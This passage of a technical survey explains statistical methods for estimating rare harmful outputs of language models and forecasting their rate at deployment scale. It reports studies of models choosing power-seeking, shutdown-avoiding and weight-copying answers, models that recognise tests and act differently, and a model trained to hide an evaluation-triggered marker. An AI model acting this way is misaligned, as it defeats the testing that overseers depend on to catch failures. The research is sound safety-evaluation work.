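Yang and colleagues tried the Markov chain method on events whose probabilities they had established independently. They report that it gave estimates for moderately frequent events but never found an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's local changes, which make it hard to find failures that are far from anything it has already produced.

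Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their test had reliable reference probabilities, whereas Dorman and colleagues had none for their most extreme scores. The results are compatible because the two teams studied different events. Dorman and colleagues studied readability, which can improve or worsen a little with each rewrite. Most of the events that Yang and colleagues built required a particular word, which is either present or absent. The chain may work well for failures that come in degrees and badly for others, although Yang and colleagues say that it can fail even with an informative score.

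The criticism appeared in September, after the paper by Dorman and colleagues and their slides of July 2026, so neither addresses it. Txus Bach has posted an independent reproduction of the TinyStories work, but it uses the same two scores, so it can't show whether the chain finds isolated failures.

### Copying promising beginnings

Copies of a response diverge more easily if the tester makes them while the model is still writing, because the model then samples the rest of each copy at random. Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from protein simulations, works this way and samples every token from the original model.

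1. The model starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. At set checkpoints, the software sorts the unfinished responses into groups that seem to have similar prospects of failure.
3. It gives each group the same number of places, by copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. When the responses are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the failures.

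Suppose that, of 1,000 unfinished responses, 990 look ordinary and ten look likely to end in failure. The software makes 500 copies from each group. The likely-to-fail group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of those copies fail and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. The estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

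Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, using a classifier that scores how toxic a story is. Early in each story the classifier has little text to score, so their best versions group responses by the model's internal activations at first and switch to the toxicity score later. The table shows results for one prompt, with a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 and 14,336 responses per run. The last row is calculated from the reference rate.

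| Basis for grouping | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Runs that gave zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| Random groups | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18 times |
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 84% | 1 |

A gain of 2.16 means that plain sampling would need 2.16 times as many responses to reach the same precision, leaving out the work of grouping. Grouping by toxicity score alone and grouping at random both did worse than plain sampling. Two other versions that started with activations had gains of 2.02 and 1.01, and a tester without a reference rate would have trouble picking the best version.

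The average estimate for the best version was within 4% of the reference, but that is partly luck, because the reference is based on only about 13 failures in a million samples and could easily be off by a quarter. Single runs were imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true rate. The main practical benefit is that a run nearly always gives an estimate above zero.

The researchers also tried StrongREJECT requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. For a request about illegal goods, the reference rate was 2.5 in 1,000. Weighted Ensemble estimated 3.1 in 1,000, and the activation-steering method of Angell and colleagues estimated 5.7 in 1,000. For two more common harms, the estimates varied slightly more between runs than plain sampling would, if the published spreads are standard deviations. That comparison is rough because there were only five runs each.

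Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate for one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Versions of Weighted Ensemble that started with activations gave estimates of about 28.5 to 29.5 from the old responses. Two methods whose proposals had been built for the old threshold gave estimates of 11.3 and 12.1.

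One of those two methods was twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend many samples in parallel, copying some and dropping others. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a "twist function" to score each unfinished response by how the finished response is likely to turn out, so that the unfinished responses resemble the beginnings of responses with the wanted property. Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no failure, this training needs examples of the failure.

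On the toxic-story prompt in the table, the twisted method's estimates varied more between runs than plain sampling's would. Its gain was about 0.47 times, by the same calculation as for Weighted Ensemble. For the illegal-goods request, it estimated zero in all five runs. In August 2026, Liu and three colleagues proposed a version with adaptive levels in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. They class it with the methods that sample from a proposal, so it may have the same difficulty when the definition of failure changes.

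### Splitting a model's activations

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu apply splitting to rare inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They use Wu and Hilton's setting, in which a small transformer outputs a particular token on only a few random inputs. Their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), works on the model's final activations instead of its input text.

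The software fits a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and draws samples from it. It then raises a required level in stages, which brings the samples closer to the point where the target token's logit exceeds all the others. After copying samples at each stage, the software moves the copies at random, biased towards more typical activations, and rejects any move that takes a copy below the current level.

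This replaces the independence assumption of Quadratic Logit Decomposition with the assumption that the fitted distribution is accurate far from typical activations. Under ideal conditions, splitting would give the right answer on average for the fitted distribution, but that distribution may assign too much or too little probability to the activations that matter. Running more samples wouldn't correct this error.

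Parulekar and Liu tested target tokens with rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, on models with one, two and four layers. They compared the methods by loss, not by the number of plain samples saved. Under a loss that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under a loss that penalised underestimates much more heavily, such as Itakura–Saito, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

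To make this choice explicit, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. If p is the reference rate and q is the estimate,

loss = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The setting α determines how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. To compare events of different rarity, the researchers multiply each loss by p^(α−2), which makes it depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true rate. With ε at zero, the losses for a tenfold error are as follows.

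| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

If α is 2 and ε is a hundredth of the true rate, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 95 instead of infinity. Researchers can therefore score raw estimates and skip Wu and Hilton's step of first adjusting them to known rates.

The choice of α can decide which method scores best, so a tester should set α before comparing methods. A method that scores best under a high α because it overestimates still doesn't provide an upper bound, since it may overestimate the probability of most tokens and badly underestimate that of the one that matters.

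### Splitting over prompts

Most of these methods need a model's weights or activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts, so it needs only the target model's answers. Its method, RareTrap, draws a short list of random numbers and uses a second, openly available model to convert it to a prompt. It picks the tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the second model) are closest to a set of calculated points. It then changes the random numbers in stages to find prompts that produce increasingly extreme answers.

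The researchers chose two behaviours with natural numerical scores, measuring very long answers by their number of tokens and repetitive answers by their share of repeated phrases. They tested ten openly available models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. They report that as few as 200 answers were enough to produce severe cases and estimate their probability. For harms without a natural score, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using embeddings instead of a handcrafted score.

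RareTrap's probability estimates varied substantially depending on which model converted the numbers to prompts. The prompts also may not resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under identical conditions, and caution against reading them as rates in deployment.

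## Extrapolating from a small test to deployment volume

A released model receives far more queries than any test contains, and the riskiest of them will probably be riskier than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky those queries will be. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query makes the model misbehave. This can be above zero even if the model never misbehaved during the test. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of test queries grows, and they extrapolate this trend to the number of queries expected in deployment.

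### From ten test queries to a forecast

1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. The tester converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22 and 50% has 0.37. Probabilities stop at 1, but scores have no limit, so a line drawn through them never forecasts a probability above 100%.
3. The tester ranks the scores and estimates for each one the survival probability S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. For the i-th highest of m queries, S is about i/m. The ten highest of 1,000 queries therefore run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.
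4. The tester fits a straight line to those ten points, ln S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. The tester extends the line to Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds.

At Q(n), the survival probability is 1/n by definition, so

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, this gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The next line that Jones and colleagues print has ln n − b in place of ln n + b, which appears to be a sign slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the method and give the formula with the plus sign.

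Under this formula, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the top 0.1% reach 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast at about 1.7%. (The printed version of the formula would give 99.6%.)

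In a test of 1,000 queries, the value for the top 0.1% comes from the single riskiest query, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The table shows the effect of such an error.

| Queries in deployment | Forecast for the worst query | If the 0.1% value were 3 in 10,000 | If it were 1 in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 19% | 1.4% |

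At 100,000 queries, the highest forecast is 19 times the lowest. The example draws its line through two points. A real fit uses ten, so an error in any one of them has less effect, but the riskiest query is at the end of the line and affects the slope more than most.

Even a perfect line would leave some uncertainty, because the worst of 100,000 queries depends on which queries arrive. If the line in the example were exactly right, the worst query would have an elicitation probability between 0.7% and 8.8% in 90% of deployments.

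The tester can also read the line in the other direction to find what share of queries exceed a chosen elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues call this share the behaviour frequency. In the example, one query in 2.4 billion would produce the misbehaviour more than half the time. This figure is much more sensitive to errors. Changing the 0.1% value by a factor of three in either direction moves the figure to one in 42 million or one in 1.7 trillion.

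Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment to estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. They draw an elicitation probability for each query, from the test results for ordinary queries and from the fitted line for the rarest ones, then combine these probabilities using the formula for aggregate risk.

### Why the line might be straight

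Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose log survival probability falls along a straight line at high values.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family by analogy with training. A language model's average loss, which is also measured as −ln p, tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation used to train it. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so −ln p for the riskiest query might fall as a power of the number of queries. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but it doesn't prove that a given model's scores will follow one.

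The three families differ in a number called the tail index, which is 0 for the Gumbel family. In the example, the score rises by 0.41 between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. With a tail index of 0, it rises by another 0.41 at every further tenfold step, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7%. With an index of 0.3, each rise is twice the last, and the forecast is 44%. With an index of −0.3, each rise is half the last, and the forecast is 0.1%.

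Ten points can't distinguish these cases. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives a standard formula for the error in an estimated tail index. For ten points and an index near 0, the error is about 0.3, though this is only a rough guide because the formula is for large samples. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 points above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts each if the threshold is the top 5%.

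Zhou also showed how a small sample can mislead. He scored the toxicity of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to the model's input, and the tail index appeared to differ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Every small sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

The scale of the score also affects the estimated tail index. The toxicity scores were probabilities, and many of the worst answers scored just below 1. On this scale, Zhou's four models seemed to have tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After he converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices for the top 1% of answers were between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel family. This is mildly encouraging for Jones and colleagues, who also use a scale without limits, though they measure a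 different quantity.

### Checking the forecasts against 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. For each subject, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

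For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The many ordinary queries then determine the forecast for the rare dangerous ones. The table gives the average log error, which is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the real value, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
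|---|---|---|
| Worst query's elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, the straight-line fit is typically off by a factor of about 50 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 250. The log-normal fit's estimate of the share of queries above a threshold is off by a factor of thousands, because a modest error in the highest scores causes a huge error in their estimated frequency.

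The line's forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A few very bad forecasts can explain why the average error was 50 even though most forecasts were much closer. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. A developer can't tell beforehand whether a particular forecast is one of these.

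The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The line underestimated the worst query's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line tends to overestimate because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score. The highest score is random, and its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to 1 in 1,800, so the line rises too steeply. This bias is too irregular to serve as a safety margin, since its size depends on how the scores are distributed and how far the tester extrapolates.

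Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, an expensive one and a cheap one that could write many more for the same money. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the better choice 79% of the time.

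All these deployments are small. The largest comparisons covered a thousandfold increase in queries, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have run their simulated deployments as tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would be only slightly further along the line on a logarithmic scale. But any error in the slope compounds with each tenfold increase, and nobody has checked a forecast at that volume.

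### Fixed sentences as stand-ins for harmful answers

For most of these results, the researchers wrote a short harmful answer on each subject and calculated the probability that the model would give it word for word. This takes a single pass through the model, with no sampling. In some tests they used only the probability of the key word, given the words before it. That probability is higher, but using it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

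A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one particular sentence is far below the probability of a harmful answer. The average difference between forecast and real probabilities was under 0.02 in every setting, which reflects how small most of these probabilities were. The sentence test can show that high scores follow a line, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would help an attacker.

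Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with real answers, sampling Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 or 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and counting the answers that contained the key word. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest rate among up to 10,000. The forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of 3, when the highest rate in the smaller set was used as the forecast. When the highest rate exceeded 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

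The forecasts were more accurate here than in the sentence test partly because the probabilities covered a narrower range. With 100 samples per query, the researchers could not measure anything below 1%, so the forecasts started from failures that were already fairly common and could not be wrong by a factor of thousands. The key word is also a loose criterion, since a refusal that mentions it would count as a failure.

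Sampling every query many times takes a lot of compute, but the fit needs only the ten highest scores, so a tester can stop sampling queries that look safe. Importance sampling or splitting could also estimate the elicitation probabilities with less compute, as Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* both propose.

### Power-seeking answers

In the second set of tests, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues asked whether a system prompt might make a model favour harmful actions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, such as "act as a patient medical assistant", that companies give a language model when they build on it. They generated about 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Forty-one questions were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown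 and 33 about copying the model's own weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned answer.

The published averages combine the three topics. For the worst system prompt, the line had an average log error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. These errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high in the test, and a forecast of a probability near 1 can't be far off. A developer would need forecasts for the questions where no test prompt had pushed the model past 50%, and on those the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The line underestimated the risk in 24% of cases.

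When the researchers forecast the share of system prompts that would push the model past 50%, the average log error was 1.05 for the line and 4.10 for the log-normal fit. The line's advantage mostly disappeared when they averaged the model's answers over ten questions instead of forecasting each one. They caution that answers to short invented questions may not reflect what the model would do in an open-ended task. The experiment is better evidence for the forecasting method than for how often Claude would seek power.

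### Rewording the same request

The worst query gets worse with volume partly because more users ask for the same thing in more ways. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. The estimated risk often differed by several orders of magnitude between versions of the same request.

The researchers then checked the result by plain sampling on 100 of the requests, taking 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

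| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The right-hand column describes the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would change the results less. Some of the rewordings also softened the request. One original request mentioned tricking a shop into a refund, and Grok-3's version left the trick out. The judge may score an answer to a milder request differently. But the share of requests answered harmfully differed by a factor of about four to six, which is too much to result from a few softened versions, and real users will soften their requests too.

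Angell and colleagues then used the reworded requests to predict the risk of queries outside the test. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for the test and 70% standing in for deployment. If F is the share of test queries whose estimated risk is at or below some threshold, then

chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n.

If one test query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a batch of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query. The predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%.

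This problem is easier than the one Jones and colleagues studied. Angell and colleagues fitted no trend, so their formula gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest in the test. Their deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. A random split would also put rewordings of the same request in both sets, so the deployment queries were probably similar to the test queries. The experiment shows that importance sampling estimates are good enough to describe a collection of queries, which is what the forecasting method needs as input.

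### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also extrapolate from one model to another. Developers usually have less safe versions of a model, such as one from before safety training, in which the misbehaviour is common. In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed Logit Path Extrapolation, in which a tester measures the misbehaviour in a series of blends between a less safe version and the safe one, then extrapolates the trend to the safe version.

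They tested it on Qwen 3 4B, an openly available model with about four billion parameters, and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. The software blends the two by running both at every token and taking a weighted average of their logits. The original model's weight is α, so α = 0 is the abliterated copy and α = 1 is the original.

1. Starting at α = 0.95, the software samples ten answers to a harmful request and counts how many comply. It lowers α in steps of 0.05 until at least half of the answers comply.
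2. It then moves back towards α = 1, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, and stops when a step produces no compliant answers.
3. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to α = 1.

Suppose the blends comply 40% of the time at α = 0.4, 13% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 1.3% at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so extending the line to the original model, at α = 1, gives 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000. This estimate takes only a few hundred answers, none of which had to come from the original model.

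Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't need the probability of each answer, so long answers don't make it unstable. It relies instead on the logarithm of the rate falling in a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri observed this in their experiments when compliance was below about 50%, but they have no theory that requires it and caution that it may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers' main result is that their method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling. They took requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. They divided these into requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts and requests with none. Each method had to tell the two groups apart.

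The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as plain sampling with a twentieth to a thirtieth of the rollouts. It also beat importance sampling, but that version used the abliterated model as the proposal, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues had used to control the importance weights.

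A good AUROC doesn't mean that the estimated rates are accurate. Suppose three requests have true rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a method estimates 10%, 2% and 0.01%. The ranking is perfect, but every estimate is a thousand times too high. A developer could use this method to find which requests to worry about, but not to predict the number of failures in 100 million conversations. The division into groups is also imprecise, because with 100,000 rollouts per request, a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of landing in the group with no failures. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't check rates much below 1 in 100,000.

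Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to a whole test procedure, such as an automated multi-turn attack, and counting how often the procedure succeeds against each blend. That would bring the method closer to estimating a rate for the model rather than for one request, but they haven't tested the idea.

### Failures that begin beyond the data

Both kinds of extrapolation assume that failures in deployment continue a pattern visible in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into parts. One is noise from the few scores that determine the line. Another arises when the trend bends away from that line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The last arises when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test missed, and it always makes the forecast too low.

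Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a kind that makes the model misbehave half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of tests, the scores are the same as if the kind didn't exist, so the forecast for 100,000 queries can still be 1.7%. But a deployment of that size has a 63% chance of receiving at least one query with a 50% risk of misbehavior. Fitting a better curve to the scores wouldn't help, because none of them come from this kind of query.

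The problem also occurs with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages from WildChat that its creators had marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050, less than a tenfold extrapolation, was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with forecasts more often too high, so the direction of the error on one set of queries can't be used to predict its direction on another.

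Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the highest scores in the deployment. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords it hadn't trained on. In an early version, the forecasts improved but the model's highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so the researchers blocked updates that would raise the risk. The final version was tested only on the kinds of queries that appeared in training, so it doesn't solve the problem of queries of a kind nobody has thought of.

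Logit Path Extrapolation can also miss a separate fault. Suppose the trend across the blends points to a rate of 1 in a million for the original model, but the original and every blend also have a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. The blends that the tester measures comply between 1% and 50% of the time, so the fault changes their rates by at most a hundredth of their value, which is too little to detect in 100 answers. The forecast is then 100 times too low. A fault that safety training introduced would be even harder to detect, because it would be weakest in the less safe blends, where the tester takes the measurements.

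Without an assumption about the shape of the trend, a small test can only loosely limit how common a kind of query is if the test didn't contain it. When a kind of query doesn't appear in a test of 1,000 queries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its share of queries, with 95% confidence. A deployment of 100,000 queries could therefore include up to 300 queries of that kind, and the test scores wouldn't reflect their risk.

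## When test behaviour does not represent deployment behaviour

Every estimate so far describes the kind of input that the tester sampled, but a released model also meets inputs that the sample didn't represent. Let e be the fraction of deployment conversations that are unlike anything in the test, u the upper bound from the test, and v the highest failure rate the model could have on the untested conversations. Then

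misbehaviour rate ≤ (1 − e) × u + e × v.

If the tester knows nothing about the untested conversations, v has to be 1, because the model might fail in all of them. The bound is then (1 − e)u + e. If e is 0.1%, a million clean tests give a bound of 0.1003%, or about 1 in 1,000, and a billion clean tests barely lower it. At 100 million conversations a day, that bound allows about 100,000 failures a day.

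The untested fraction can be much larger than 0.1%. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled no conversations with attached files. If 5% of conversations had attachments, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate for all traffic could not fall below 5% without a further argument about how the model behaves in those conversations.

### What could justify a lower bound

The tester can argue that e is small, that v is small, or both. The table gives the bound after a million clean tests.

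| Untested fraction e | v = 100% | v = 1% | v = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

Lowering v takes few tests. By the rule of three, 300 tests without misbehaviour on a random sample of the missing conversations bring v down to 1%. With e at 0.1%, this lowers the overall bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 77,000, which no number of extra tests on the familiar conversations could do. The random sample is the difficult part. A developer could collect conversations with attachments, because users are already having such conversations. But if a tester invents 300 conversations about an unreleased tool, the result applies only to conversations like the invented ones.

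A tester can estimate e with a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose the tester sorts a million conversations into kinds, and 500 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next conversation is of a kind missing from the sample is then about 500 in a million, or 0.05%. This estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the kinds. It also holds only if traffic stays the same, so it leaves out anything new that users start doing after the release.

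If the tester has a separate 95% bound for each of u, e and v, the 5% error rates can add up, so the tester is guaranteed only 85% confidence that all three bounds hold.

A model that handles a million test conversations well will probably handle most others well too, so a failure rate near 100% on untested conversations is implausible for an ordinary fault. Such a rate is more plausible if the model behaves well because it is being tested.

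### When a model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model recognises every test and behaves well only when it recognises one, then nearly all of its behaviour in deployment is untested.

Williams and colleagues measured three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used automated monitors to search the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the developer oversees or grades it.

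| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 62–76% of alignment-test samples | 0.12% |
| Explicit statement of being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment-test samples | 0.018% |

When GPT-5.2 instead answered prefixes from real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The alignment tests looked for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and for cheating on tasks such as impossible coding problems. The traditional tests also included mathematics and programming benchmarks. The classifier used to tell tests from real conversations relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook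 for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The top row of the table shows only that a reader who is asked can recognise the tests. The copy of GPT-5.2 that classified the transcripts was given the whole exchange and asked a direct question, while the GPT-5.2 that wrote the answers had neither. The other two rows are closer to the model's behaviour because they describe its own reasoning during the test. Monitors also judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, though this is not a comparison of misbehaviour rates.

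On these figures, a model that misbehaved only in conversations the classifier labelled as real could pass nearly every traditional test and still misbehave in up to 95% of real conversations. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this.

The simulated result is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would continue conversations containing an older model's answers, and it might detect the difference in style.

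Counting explicit statements also misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In real ChatGPT traffic, statements by the model that it was being evaluated fell from 10.3 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may suspect a test less often, or it may only mention it less often.

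### Experiments that changed awareness

Researchers can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness and measuring the behaviour again. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, began every prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all the models, the note increased stated awareness and greatly reduced the bias. The note may also have acted as a hint to answer carefully, so awareness alone might have reduced the bias less.

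Anthropic has worked in the opposite direction, by suppressing the internal activations associated with suspecting a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing features that respond to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly reduced its stated awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model, and limited effects elsewhere (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi). Anthropic also reported only modest behavioural effects for Opus 4.8, but called the signs of awareness worth watching.

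Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would do the same with real users and the test would be accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because suppressing the activations could remove the model's means of recognising suspicious requests as well as any distortion of the test.

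A model that recognises a test can also misbehave more than it would in real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that, on requests from the FORTRESS dataset, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing stated awareness barely changed the answers of open models. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by multiplying every measured rate by the same factor.

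All these experiments concern behaviours common enough to measure in an ordinary test. If suppressing awareness raises misbehaviour across an audit from 2% to 3%, the same change might raise the rate of a one-in-a-million failure to 1.5 or 10 in a million. An audit of a few thousand runs would almost certainly show no such failure in either case.

### Triggers that random inputs will not hit

A model may also respond to a cue that the test inputs don't contain. Donnelly and colleagues built a harmless example from Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, the X100 series, that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention the symbol or any suspicion of being evaluated in its reasoning. The table shows how often it added the symbol to its answers.

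| Instructions to the model | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| "You are an X100 model" (paraphrased) | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| The same, plus a statement that this is an evaluation | 94.3% | 99.9% |

If the symbol were a dangerous action, a test on harmful requests without special instructions would not have detected it, and running the test a thousand times longer would not have revealed the 94.3%.

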